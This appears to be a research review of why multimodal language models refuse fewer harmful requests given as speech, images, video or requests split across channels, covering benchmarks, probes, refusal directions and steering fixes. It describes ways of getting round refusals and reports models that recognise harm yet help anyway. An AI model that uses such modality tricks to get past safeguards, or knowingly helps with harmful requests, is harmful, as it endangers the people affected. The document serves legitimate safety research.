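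The choice of judge can reverse a result. Wang and colleagues rescored some of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's answers with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. Both Llama Guard and the original judge rated about 81% of answers to typed HarmBench requests as safe. For a set of requests that combined text and video, the share rated safe fell to 57.9% under the original judge but rose to 100% under Llama Guard. Yang and colleagues also relied on Llama Guard. There is no sign that it exaggerated the loss of refusals in their speech models, since it rated more answers to spoken HarmBench requests as safe than the original judge did (92% against 83.5%).

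Differences in definition affect the reported rates even when the judges are accurate. Suppose a model understands 100 spoken requests, refuses 71, gives harmful help with 20 and answers the remaining 9 harmlessly. Guo and colleagues would report 29% unsafe because they would include the harmless answers, while Pan and colleagues would report 20% unsafe and Wang and colleagues 80% safe. Both teams that excluded misunderstood requests checked their judges against people. Pan and colleagues had three annotators label 600 answers. Their judge matched each annotator on at least 99% of refusal labels and at least 94% of safety labels, but on only 89% to 93% of the labels for understanding, which determine which answers are counted in every percentage.

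How much refusal a model can lose depends on how often it refuses typed requests to begin with, and that rate varies with the requests. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused over 90% of the typed instructions in AdvBench but only 71.8% of those it understood in Omni-SafetyBench. AdvBench has been public since 2023, and its instructions are mostly blatantly harmful. High refusal rates on it may not carry over to requests whose harm is less obvious, in any modality.

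### When are two inputs the same request?

Premise 1 is easiest to defend for a recording or a picture of the exact sentence, but even here something can change, because a picture of a sentence is not obviously an instruction. Pan and colleagues give the example of an answer that only reports the text in the image, which they count as a failure to understand. A typed prompt telling the model to act on the picture removes that ambiguity, but a prompt can also push the model towards helping, as it did with Qwen-Audio. A fair comparison therefore uses the same prompt around the typed request, as Yang and colleagues did.

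It is much harder to argue that a generated illustration changes only the form of a request, because the illustration may leave out the harm. When the key phrase appeared as lettering in a picture, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 63.8% of requests and gave harmful help with 4.4%. When an illustration replaced the lettering, refusals fell to 26.4%, but harmful help rose only to 5.4%. Many of the illustrated requests were probably no longer clearly harmful, so the 37-point drop in refusals is misleading on its own.

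It is disputed whether dividing a request between typed text and another channel changes only its form. Under Wang and colleagues' information test, a divided request can count as the same request because its parts together contain everything in the original sentence, and the researchers conclude that the lost refusals are independent of content. But the test doesn't account for the extra inference needed to connect the typed reference with the phrase in the other channel. A model could fail to refuse because of that step even if the change of modality did no harm.

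The researchers acknowledge that splitting a request's meaning might confuse the models. They reply that omni-modal models are meant to combine information from several channels, and that people who want harmful answers will exploit any weakness in this. That is a good reason to fix the problem, but it doesn't show that refusals of the original sentences were shallow. The harmless requests are better evidence that the models could handle the split. In a run without a system prompt, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered 88.8% of the harmless requests split between text and a picture, and about 98% of those split between text and audio or video. However, the judge only decided whether the model answered normally, and a model can do that after missing part of the question.

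A plain-text control would help show whether refusals fall because of the modality or because the model has to combine two pieces of a request. It would split the request into two typed texts, with a reference in one and the key phrase in the other. Neither AdvBench-Omni nor Omni-SafetyBench includes this control. If refusals fell just as far in plain text, combining the pieces would explain the loss and the modality would be incidental. Wang and colleagues suggest the opposite control for future work, in which every channel carries the complete request. Any loss there could not come from having to combine pieces.

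## Does the model recognise the harm it fails to refuse?

A drop in refusals does not show whether the model noticed the harm in a recording or picture before it helped. The table sorts responses to harmful requests in a new form, such as speech, by whether the model recognised the harm and whether it refused. Each combination has a different implication for how deep safety training goes.

| | The model refuses | The model helps |
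|---|---|---|
| It recognises the harm | The harm may have caused the refusal. No refusal is lost, so premise 3 fails for this request. | The model does not lack the knowledge. Either premise 4 is false or its typed refusals never depended on recognition. |
| It does not recognise the harm | Something else caused the refusal, such as the topic, the wording or general caution. | The model missed the harm in this form. This shows little about why it refused the typed request. |

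Choosing between the two explanations in the top-right cell requires changing the model's recognition of harm and checking whether its refusals change too. The clearest attempt at this used only text.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to close the user's turn and open the model's. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last of these added tokens, in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Leaving out the added tokens lowered the refusal rate for harmful instructions from 96–100% to 59–85%, which suggests that part of the decision to refuse forms at those tokens.

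Harm and refusal normally go together, so the researchers relied on the exceptions: harmful instructions that a model had answered, and harmless ones that it had refused. They averaged the activations of refused harmful instructions and, separately, those of answered harmless instructions. For any other activation h they then computed

s = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, answered harmless average)

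A positive s means that h is more like the refused harmful instructions. At the last token of the instruction, harmful instructions that the model answered still had positive scores on average, and harmless ones that it refused had negative scores. At the last added token, the signs were mostly reversed. The activations therefore grouped instructions mainly by harm at the end of the instruction, and mainly by the model's response just before the answer.

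Subtracting one average from the other at each position gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2 their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Yet steering Llama 3 along the harmfulness direction made it refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. This is evidence that a harm signal influences Llama 3's refusals of typed requests. In the other two models the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals.

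Since both directions can cause refusals, the researchers needed a task in which the two directions would have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model normally answers "No" for harmless requests. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", whereas steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", as one would expect if the refusal direction carries a tendency to decline. For harmful requests, steering against the harmfulness direction produced "No", but steering against the refusal direction did not.

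This result may not hold in every model. In a similar test by Reblitz-Richardson, adding a harm direction reversed 33% of the answers from Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter run that matched the size of the added vector and compared it with random directions. *HARC* (2026) also found that the separation depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were tightly coupled in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones.

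How often the harm signal survives when a model fails to refuse varies by model, which the averages don't show. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* used the score at the end of the instruction, averaged over layers, as a detector. Of the harmful instructions that each model had answered, the detector classed 93.9% as harmful for Llama 2, but only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. The researchers set the cut-off at zero, so a tuned detector might do better. Still, the figures suggest that even when requests are typed, models sometimes recognise the harm and help anyway, and sometimes miss it.

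Models can also stop refusing harmful requests while still recognising them as harmful. After further training on 50 to 400 examples of harmful compliance, the models began to accept new harmful instructions, but their harm scores hardly changed. This result shows only that retraining can have this effect.

### Asking about spoken requests

With speech and video, researchers can also question the model directly. *Safety for Whom?* introduced STOU, a benchmark of 2,902 clips from wearable cameras, each 3 to 10 seconds long. A synthetic voice asks for help with something harmful, and the harm may fall on the user, someone in view, someone elsewhere or nobody in particular. The researchers tested refusals in ten models and understanding in nine.

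To test understanding, the researchers asked each model what the user wanted to do and whether that action could plausibly cause harm. If so, the model had to identify who would suffer, how and with what consequence. GPT-4.1 compared these replies with reference answers. A request counted as understood if the model identified the action correctly and scored at least 3 out of 5 on the harm. They chose that threshold because it agreed best with human reviewers, with a balanced accuracy of 0.894 on 225 responses.

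The first four columns of figures are percentages of all requests. Dividing those percentages gives the last two columns, which show the refusal rates for requests the model understood and for those it didn't.

| Model | Understood, refused | Not understood, refused | Understood, answered | Not understood, answered | Refusal rate if understood | Refusal rate if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
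| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 23.5 | 43.9 | 42 | 26 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 15.5 | 7.2 | 35.6 | 41.7 | 30 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 7.2 | 6.2 | 24.0 | 62.6 | 23 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 13.9 | 9.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 | 30 | 18 |
| VITA-1.5 | 4.3 | 21.7 | 9.4 | 64.5 | 31 | 25 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 7.1 | 26.7 | 12.8 | 53.4 | 36 | 33 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 30.0 | 15.6 | 17.7 | 36.7 | 63 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.1 | 7.2 | 35.6 | 22.1 | 50 | 25 |
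| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9 | 11.2 | 9.9 | 6.0 | 88 | 65 |

Together, the nine models refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of the rest. Much of that gap comes from Meta's Muse Spark, without which the rates are about 40% and 23%. Each model refused a larger share of the requests it understood than of the rest, although the difference was very small for Baichuan-Omni-1.5. This pattern does not prove that understanding caused the refusals, because a blatantly harmful request is both easier to understand and more likely to resemble the examples in refusal training.

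Some models refuse requests without understanding the harm. VITA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B each refused about a quarter of the requests, but 83% of VITA's refusals came without this understanding, compared with 41% of Qwen's. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 gave a brief refusal when asked for help with secretly recording another person, then judged the same request harmless when questioned about it.

In *Safety for Whom?*, all seven open models most often missed the harm and answered. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, often recognised the harm and helped anyway. It correctly identified the intention, the victim and the loss of privacy in the recording request, yet still gave concrete assistance.

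Pooled over all nine models, the harm was recognised in 35% of the requests that the models failed to refuse. The share was 62% for both Gemini 3 Flash and Muse Spark, but only 13% for VITA-1.5. The weaker models failed mostly because they missed the harm, while the two strongest recognised it in most of their failures and answered anyway.

These figures do not measure how much safety is lost when requests are spoken instead of typed, because the tests included no typed versions. Speech is unlikely to be the main reason for the low refusal rates. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused 23% of these spoken requests, but more than 90% of the blatantly harmful instructions read aloud in tests by Wang and colleagues. The requests in STOU are less obviously harmful and often depend on the scene.

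Some supposed failures of understanding may also be disagreements about what counts as harm. Muse Spark understood 92.4% of requests that threatened someone in view but only 65.0% of those that threatened the user. Models most often judged a request entirely harmless when it put only the user at risk, and the researchers suggest that the models may treat such risks as a personal choice.

Sometimes the answer itself contains evidence that the model recognised the harm but did not refuse. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* manually reviewed harmful answers to questions about several pictures and found some that raised safety concerns and then gave the harmful procedure. *Compositional Unalignment* calls this "informed compliance". Such cases are harder to dismiss as a product of the researcher's questions, because nobody had prompted the model to look for harm.

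### Harm that appears only in combination

A model can also read both parts of an input correctly but miss the danger in their combination. In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) collected 8,187 pairs, each made up of a real photograph and a written query. Annotators rated the photograph, the query and the pair separately as safe, borderline or unsafe, and the researchers asked 17 models to classify the pairs.

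When the picture, the text and the pair were all unsafe, models labelled the pair correctly about 90% of the time. When the picture and the text were each safe but the pair was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55% in the five models plotted. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33%, so some models did worse than chance. Part of the drop may reflect uncertainty about severity, since calling an unsafe pair borderline also counted as wrong.

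In 34% of the errors in one breakdown, the model had correctly classified the picture and the text separately, so a failure to see what was in the picture cannot explain those errors. Telling the model to assess the picture, the text and then the combination raised GPT-4o's F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, from 45.8 to 54.4. It did not improve Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which was about 65, compared with 91 for human annotators.

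These are failures of recognition, so they belong in the bottom-right cell of the first table. They may explain some of the harmful help that models give with divided requests, but they don't explain the help given when whole sentences are read aloud. They also don't show whether a model that classifies a pair correctly would refuse it.

In a separate test of refusals by Palaskar and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 refused 90.8% of unsafe pairs when told to prioritise harmlessness but 53.9% when told to prioritise helpfulness. Its refusals of borderline pairs, most of which deserved an answer, fell from 62.4% to 10.4%. Since the pairs were the same under both instructions, a change in the model's threshold for refusing is a simpler explanation than a change in what it could recognise.

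### Do pictures make requests look harmless?

A picture might instead weaken the model's recognition of harm by making its internal representation of a harmful input resemble that of a harmless one. Zou, Kang and colleagues tested this in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025), using two older vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They paired each request containing a picture with a text version that replaced the picture with a caption, then trained probes to tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

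Probes trained and tested on the text versions were about 90% accurate in the middle layers, while those trained and tested on the versions with pictures reached only about 65%. When the researchers applied the text-trained probe to picture inputs, it labelled about 95% of the safe requests as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones. The picture had moved most activations to the safe side of the boundary learned from text. The models gave harmful help more often when this shift more closely followed the direction from unsafe to safe text. Removing the part of the shift along that direction restored refusals.

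The captions complicate the comparison because they may have made the text versions easier to classify as harmful for reasons other than modality. The model that wrote them was given the request as well as the picture, and a caption can state outright what a viewer would have to infer.

The shift toward the "safe" side may not show that the model mistook the request for a harmless one. Zou and colleagues measured activations at the last token of the input, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* argues that this position mainly reflects whether the model will refuse. If so, an activation on the safe side may simply resemble those of requests that the model answers, and the shift describes only the lost refusal. The 65% result is harder to reinterpret, because a probe trained on picture inputs could barely separate safe from unsafe ones. The information was therefore hard to extract,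 at least at that position.

The shift cannot be a general effect of adding a picture, either. In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), attaching a blank picture raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate from 12% to 63% on harmless requests that sound dangerous, but the rate on neutral requests stayed at 2%. Since the picture was blank, the increase in refusals must have come from how the model handles a picture and a request together.

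*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* suggests that models respond more reliably to harmful words in a picture than to harmful scenes. When asked the same neutral question about both kinds of image, ten models refused 61–100% of pictures of harmful text and 10–93% of natural harmful images. Part of this gap may be reasonable, because a photograph of something harmful is not in itself a request to do it.

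In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of refusal before the model had produced any answer. They converted each layer's activation at the end of the input into scores for every token in the vocabulary, then measured how closely those scores matched a list of refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot". For unsafe inputs, the match tended to strengthen in the middle layers and weaken towards the final ones. For indirect harmful requests with generated pictures, the match was weaker and peaked in later layers. Later peaks were associated with more harmful answers.

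A detector based on this measure separated harmful inputs from harmless ones well, with an AUROC of 0.764 to 0.997 on picture inputs in three models. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. So the activations distinguished many harmful inputs, including some that the models went on to answer. But like the scores in *V-DEAL*, a match with refusal words measures how close the model is to refusing, not whether it recognises harm. Zou and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both used only the last position of the input. Repeating their tests at the last word of the user's request would help show whether a picture weakens the model's recognition of harm or only its refusal.

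### How much moral knowledge do refusals use?

Even when recognising harm leads to refusal, the refusal may draw on only a small part of what the model has learned. Reblitz-Richardson's study of OLMo-3 began with a set of directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text. These directions formed during pretraining, unlike the refusal direction, and changed little afterwards except for one rotation during supervised fine-tuning.

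He then wrote pairs of similarly worded requests, one harmful and one harmless. He copied activations from one request into the processing of the other and measured how far the model's refusal signal and its moral-judgement signal moved. He also copied only the first k moral directions to calculate their share of the full effect. With k = 1, 3, 8 and 16, the share for moral judgement was 0.05, 0.46, 0.59 and 0.66. For refusal it was 0.03, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.24, so adding directions beyond the third did not increase it. A single harm direction accounted for 0.33 of the effect on refusal.

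On this account, OLMo-3 refuses in response to a signal that something is harmful and makes little use of its wider moral knowledge. The effect of removing the refusal direction is consistent with this. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while accuracy on moral judgements went from 75% to 73%. However, the evidence is thin, because it rests on 42 pairs and the 95% interval for the difference between judgement and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39. OLMo-3 is also an unusual model to generalise from, since it refused only about 17% of requests at the top of a scale of harmful intent.

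In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the moral directions carried 0.85 of the effect on refusals and 0.79 of the effect on judgements, and removing the refusal direction lowered the model's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive, and Reblitz-Richardson had only correlations for GPT-OSS-20B.

Even if the account is right about OLMo-3, it does not support the claim that refusal depends on surface features, because the signal that drove the model's refusals separated harmful from harmless requests with similar wording. A person can likewise refuse to sell a product because it is dangerous, without working through the ethics of the sale. The study used only text, so it does not show whether the same harm signal appears when the request is spoken, which is what matters for the argument.

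### Is recognition the same as understanding?

Someone who thinks safety training is shallow can object that none of these tests measures understanding. A probe may detect only words that are common in dangerous requests, and one that works on one kind of sentence may fail on another. Steering partly answers this objection, because a direction that changes the model's judgement of harm must contain information the model can use. But steering doesn't show whether that information represents harm or only a dangerous topic.

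A correct answer to a direct question about harm may not show that the model would recognise the harm unprompted, because the question leads it to look for harm. STOU contains only harmful requests, so it cannot show how often a model would wrongly report harm in a harmless one. A model still cannot pass by always answering yes, because it must also identify the action and adequately describe the harm. VLSU includes safe and borderline pairs, so it can check whether a model reports harm where there is none.

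The tests can also miss recognition that a model has. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed the weights that a model uses to generate harmful content. The model could still reason about harm, but it sometimes refused to explain or detect it, which a tester could mistake for ignorance. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) instructed three vision-language models to be cautious, and the models then declined harmless questions that they had previously answered. Corrupting the picture still changed the score of the first word of their replies, so the models were using the picture even when they declined to describe it.

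The stronger reply is that a model can understand a harm and still help with the request, if understanding means being able to say who would suffer and how. Gemini 3 Flash often did this, and people also cause harms they understand. On this definition, premise 4 needs a further reason why a model that acts on its understanding of typed requests would also act on its understanding of spoken ones.

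One could instead define understanding to include a consistent tendency to act on the harm. Premise 4 would then be true almost by definition, but the conclusion would be weaker. Saying that a model with lost refusals lacks understanding would mean only that it does not refuse consistently across forms of input, which the refusal counts had already shown.

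## Where inside the model is the refusal lost?

If a model can understand a harmful request in an image or speech and would refuse it in text, it must lose the refusal somewhere between the encoder and the first words of its answer. Wang and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and D'Incà and colleagues each looked for the cause by comparing activations on text and non-text inputs, then tried to restore refusals by changing the activations while the model was running. If a small change makes the model refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, the model probably still has some means of producing those refusals.

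### A signal that fades after layer 12

Wang and colleagues followed the refusal signal through the layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. At each layer they computed a refusal direction v from typed requests by the usual subtraction of averages. With m as the average activation on the harmless ones, they scored the activation h of any other input as

p = (h − m)·v / (v·v)

On this scale the average harmless typed request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1.

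Harmful requests contained entirely in a picture, video or recording scored above 0.9 at every layer after the 16th. Requests split between text and another modality started similarly, reaching about 0.95 at layer 12, but their scores then dropped sharply and recovered to only about 0.7. This fits the model's lower refusal rate of about 75% on these requests.

The high score at layer 12 suggests that the encoder passed on the request, but a score this early may not measure refusal. The vector v separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and at layer 12 much of that difference could be whether the request mentions a dangerous topic. Guo and colleagues avoided the early layers in their analysis because they found the refusal direction less stable there. If the early score reflects topic, the content of a divided request was present by layer 12, and later layers did not fully turn it into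 a refusal.

Wang and colleagues then calculated a refusal vector for each form in the same way and compared it with the vector for typed requests.

| Form of the request | Cosine similarity to the typed vector | Length relative to the typed vector |
|---|---|---|
| Whole, picture | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Whole, speech | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Whole, video | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Divided, text and another modality | 0.73–0.86 | 0.45–0.72 |

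The vectors for whole pictures and recordings almost match the typed one. For divided requests, the vector points 30 to 43 degrees away from the typed one and is much shorter. The signal along the typed direction equals the vector's relative length times the cosine of that angle, so both changes weaken it. For example, a length of 0.6 and a cosine of 0.8 leave 0.48 of the signal. Taking logarithms separates the two contributions by turning the product into a sum (here, −0.51 for length and −0.22 for direction). Across the six non-text forms, the researchers attribute 88.3% of the variance to length and 9.8% to direction.

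A shorter vector means the average harmful request and the average harmless one are closer together. The harmful average includes requests that the model answered. If 75% of divided requests had a full signal and the other 25% had none, the average score would be 0.75, close to the observed 0.7. We therefore can't tell from the average score whether every request lost part of its signal or a quarter of them lost all of it. But the vectors for divided requests are shorter than this mixture would make them, so either many refused requests also had weaker signals or the harmless requests had moved towards refusal.

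### Drift away from typed requests

Guo and colleagues proposed that the new modality moves activations into a region where the model's refusal mechanism works poorly. They defined the refusal direction at each layer from typed harmful requests alone:

r = (average activation on refused harmful requests) − (average activation on answered harmful requests)

Both groups consist of harmful requests, so r should carry less information about harm and more about whether the model refuses. However, a well-trained model answers few harmful requests. The calibration set was AdvBench, which has 520 instructions, and if a model refused 90% of them, only 52 would remain for the second average.

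To measure modality drift, they took 472 harmful requests from Omni-SafetyBench in all their forms. They averaged the displacement d from the activation on the typed request to the activation on its non-text counterpart. They then removed the part of d that lies along r:

g = d − [(d·r)/(r·r)] r

The remainder g is orthogonal to r, meaning that movement along g does not change the refusal score h·r. The correction subtracts some multiple λ of it from the activation:

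h′ = h − λg

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, with r = (2, 0) and d = (−1, 3). Then d·r = −2 and r·r = 4, so g = (−1, 3) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 3). A request whose activation is (3, 1) when typed would have activation (2, 4) when spoken, with a refusal score of 2 × 2 = 4. Correcting it with λ = 0.5 gives (2, 2.5), but the score stays at 4, as it would for any λ, because g·r = 0.

The refusals come back in later layers, which process the corrected activation differently. To extend the example, suppose that for a harmful request the next layer adds 3 minus the second number to the first, or adds nothing if that difference is negative. It raises the first number of the typed request at (3, 1) from 3 to 5, but leaves the uncorrected spoken request at (2, 4) unchanged. With λ = 1, the correction moves the spoken request to (2, 1), and the next layer then raises its first number from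 2 to 4. The layer could already strengthen the refusal signal, but the uncorrected spoken request lay outside the region where it does so.

Guo and colleagues measured this effect by applying small corrections in earlier layers and recording how much the refusal score changed at a later one. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the change grew through the middle and late layers. It was larger for harmful requests that the model had originally answered than for those it had refused. Before any correction, all three models they tested also gave more harmful answers when drift was greater. As drift increased, refused and answered requests overlapped more along r.

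There are two reasons to doubt that g contains only the effect of modality. It is orthogonal to one refusal direction, but Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that can control refusal independently, and g could overlap with another of them. The researchers also calculated the drift using only harmful requests. If pictures and recordings weaken the signal of harm, the average drift includes that loss, and subtracting the drift would add some of the signal back to every input, including harmless ones. The correction's effect on harmless inputs is therefore an important test.

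### How much refusal the correction restores

Increasing a fixed λ generally reduced unsafe compliance. Small values sometimes improved performance on ordinary multimodal tasks, but large values made it worse. The drift also carries useful information about the picture or sound, and the researchers attribute the worse performance to losing that information.

Their adaptive version, ReGap, is meant to limit this drawback. It first applies a trial correction with λ = 0.1 and measures the change in the refusal score at one later layer. If the change exceeds a cut-off, it uses the stronger of two preset corrections, and otherwise the weaker one. Average unsafe compliance on Omni-SafetyBench fell from 65.7% to 20.8% for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, from 64.1% to 27.8% for MiniCPM-o-4.5, and from 54.5% to 27.5% for Qwen3-Omni.

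These rates count every understood request that the model did not refuse, so Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's refusal rate rose from 34.3% to 79.2% under ReGap. Pan and colleagues found a refusal rate of 52.6% for the same model on text. Their judge and settings differed, but the gap suggests that ReGap also makes the model refuse some requests it would not have refused as text.

One result is hard to reconcile with the proposed explanation. For MiniCPM-o-4.5, ReGap assigned 99% of harmful recordings accompanied by text to the strong setting, which is listed as 0.00, meaning no correction. Yet unsafe compliance on these inputs reportedly fell from 35.2% to 16.6%. Unless the listed setting is wrong, removing drift did not cause that fall. The benefit also differed between models. On MM-SafetyBench, which pairs pictures with text, ReGap reduced unsafe compliance from 76.8% to 14.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B but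 only from 69.8% to 65.4% for MiniCPM-o-4.5.

The method of Zou and colleagues removes the part of the displacement along the text-derived direction, which is the part that g leaves out. When Guo and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, unsafe compliance fell from 65.7% to 33.1%, so drift orthogonal to r may not be the whole cause. But the model's accuracy on MMAU, a test of audio understanding, also fell from 66.0% to 3.2%, so some of the drop in unsafe compliance may have occurred because the model could no longer answer properly.

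### Text directions applied to pictures

D'Incà and colleagues found that refusal directions computed from text also affect how models respond to pictures. They then looked for a way to make the effect more selective, and tested it by asking five models to describe safe and unsafe pictures from the ViSU dataset.

The earlier result for Gemma 3 showed that pictures can move activations along the refusal direction whatever they depict. To estimate this shared shift, the researchers gave each model 128 images of random colours and averaged the activations. After they subtracted that average, activations for unsafe pictures lay closer to those for refused text, and activations for safe pictures lay closer to those for answered text. Eight images worked nearly as well as 128, which suggests that much of the shift is constant and has little to do with what a picture shows.

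Their method, MARS, subtracts this average and checks whether the activation points towards refusal. If it does, MARS pushes it further in that direction at a single layer, chosen using text and the coloured images. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each model refused to describe. The last two columns show the results without the subtraction.

| Model | Unsafe, unmodified | Unsafe, MARS | Safe, MARS | Unsafe, no subtraction | Safe, no subtraction |
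|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 1.3 | 26.4 | 4.0 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 7.3 | 97.1 | 99.2 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 10.3 | 72.8 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 2.2 | 97.9 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.6 | 66.4 | 5.3 |

Without the subtraction, Molmo2 refused almost every picture and InternVL refused most of the safe ones. The subtraction mattered less for Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5, which refused only 4% and 5% of safe pictures without it. In both Qwen models, the subtraction also reduced refusals of unsafe pictures, so it removed part of what had been causing those refusals.

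A high score along a refusal direction also need not lead to a refusal. Before any correction, Gemma 3's activations on safe pictures pointed strongly towards refusal, yet the model refused only about 0.1% of those pictures. Zou and colleagues found the opposite shift in two older models, where pictures moved activations towards the safe side. A shift in one particular direction therefore cannot be the general reason why models fail to refuse harmful pictures. In the models tested by D'Incà and colleagues, comparing a picture's activation with those of other pictures was more informative than comparing it with those of typed requests.

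ViSU tests whether the text direction can sort pictures by content. It doesn't test whether a lost refusal has returned, because asking for a description of an unsafe picture is not the same as making a harmful request. HADES, a set of harmful pictures with typed instructions, comes closer to testing this. Molmo2 refused 89.4% of the inputs when the instruction stated the harm, but 17.2% when the wording was neutral and only the picture showed the harm. MARS raised the lower rate to 92.0%. Gemma 3's refusal rate fell from 85.7% to 17.9% with neutral wording, and MARS raised it to only 59.2%.

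Results on video also depended on the model. MARS raised refusals of unsafe videos from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL, although it used no video to find the direction. In InternVL 3.5, refusals rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%.

### Different meanings of "refusal direction"

All three papers use the term "refusal direction", or "refusal vector", but they contrast different groups of inputs.

| Paper | Average over | Minus the average over | What else may differ between the groups |
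|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | all harmful requests | all harmless requests | harm and topic |
| Guo and colleagues | refused harmful requests | answered harmful requests | how obvious the harm is |
| D'Incà and colleagues | refused harmful requests | answered harmless requests | harm and topic |

The choice affects how to interpret each result. The shorter vector that Wang and colleagues report for divided requests may reflect a weaker tendency to refuse, poorer recognition of harm, or both, so it doesn't show whether the model missed the harm or recognised it without refusing.

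The direction used by Guo and colleagues, r, is the closest to refusal itself. But if the model mostly refused the more blatant harmful requests, r would also carry some information about how blatant a request is. Their study also found a different kind of loss. As drift grows, r becomes worse at separating the requests a model refuses from those it answers. This could happen even if the model still distinguished harmful from harmless requests perfectly well.

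D'Incà and colleagues used a direction that combines harm and refusal. This suited their purpose of finding unsafe pictures, but it leaves open which of the two carries over from text to images. A direction that represented only dangerous topics could sort the pictures just as well, and pushing the model along it could still cause refusals because refused requests were on one side of the contrast used to find the direction.

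Because of these differences, the three results do not establish a single mechanism. A shorter vector, greater overlap between refused and answered requests, and a constant shift along the refusal direction could occur together in one model or separately. No two of the papers applied their measures to the same model and inputs, so it is unclear how often these changes occur together.

The location of the loss is known only roughly. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the signal for divided requests fell after layer 12. The recovery that Guo and colleagues observed appeared in middle and late layers, and MARS worked at layers 22 to 26, depending on the model. These results suggest that the refusal is lost in processing after the backbone receives the request. But a repair can work at a different layer from the one where the fault arose.

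### What the repairs show

None of these repairs changes the model's weights. MARS finds its direction without any unsafe pictures, and ReGap needs example inputs to estimate the drift but no safety training. When these repairs restore refusals, the backbone must still contain a mechanism that can produce them. The better explanation for the loss in these cases is therefore that the new input fails to activate this mechanism, rather than that multimodal training destroyed it.

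The models seem to have one refusal mechanism that several modalities can reach, instead of a separate one for each. Guo and colleagues calculated a refusal direction for each form of input in Omni-SafetyBench and found the directions highly similar in late layers, and most similar in the last one. The vectors that Wang and colleagues calculated for whole pictures and recordings were also close to the one for typed text.

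LLaVA 1.5, an older model with weak safety training, refused only 33 of the 100 harmful typed prompts that D'Incà and colleagues used to find its direction, and almost none of the harmful pictures. MARS raised its refusals of pictures by 28 percentage points on ViSU and 32 on HADES, to roughly the same low rate as in text, though the prompts and pictures were not matched. One would expect this if MARS mainly engages an existing tendency to refuse.

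These results support the explanation that a model can recognise harmful content without that recognition triggering a refusal. They also show that refusal can be shallow, in the sense that it covers too few kinds of input, even when the mechanism behind it works. But they do not show that the mechanism responds to an understanding of harm, since harmful wording could also have triggered the restored refusals.

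A direction derived from sentences separated the safe pictures in ViSU from the unsafe ones, even though the models were asked for a description in both cases. This is evidence against a mechanism that depends only on wording, because wording could explain the results only if many of the pictures contained harmful text. The direction must therefore reflect some content that sentences and pictures can share. That content could be harm or a topic such as violence. Testing which it is would require pairs of pictures on the same topic, with only one harmful picture in each pair.

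### Does steering simply make the model refuse more?

A higher refusal rate may not show what the model had lost, because pushing a model towards refusal can raise the rate anyway. Adding r directly, for example, reduced the unsafe compliance of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to 3.3%, compared with 20.8% under ReGap. But its accuracy on OmniBench, a multiple-choice test that combines pictures and sound, fell from 32.4% to 15.0%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the model must often have failed to choose an option, as it would if it were refusing indiscriminately.

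Weaker steering gives a different result. Wang and colleagues added the typed refusal vector to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B at layers 15 to 17, at varying strengths, and tested the model on harmful and harmless divided requests. The last column below is the percentage of harmful requests handled safely minus the percentage of harmless requests not answered normally. A model that treated both kinds alike would score 0, and a perfect model would score 100.

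| Steering strength | Harmful requests handled safely (%) | Harmless requests answered normally (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 95.2 | 74.1 |
| 0.02 | 91.9 | 93.7 | 85.6 |
| 0.05 | 94.5 | 80.0 | 74.5 |
| 0.10 | 99.9 | 38.8 | 38.7 |

At the lowest strength, the model handled harmful requests safely 13 points more often and answered harmless ones normally only 1.5 points less often. The weak push therefore made the model better at treating the two kinds of request differently, rather than just increasing refusals across the board. At the highest strength, refusals did increase indiscriminately, and the model failed to answer most of the harmless requests.

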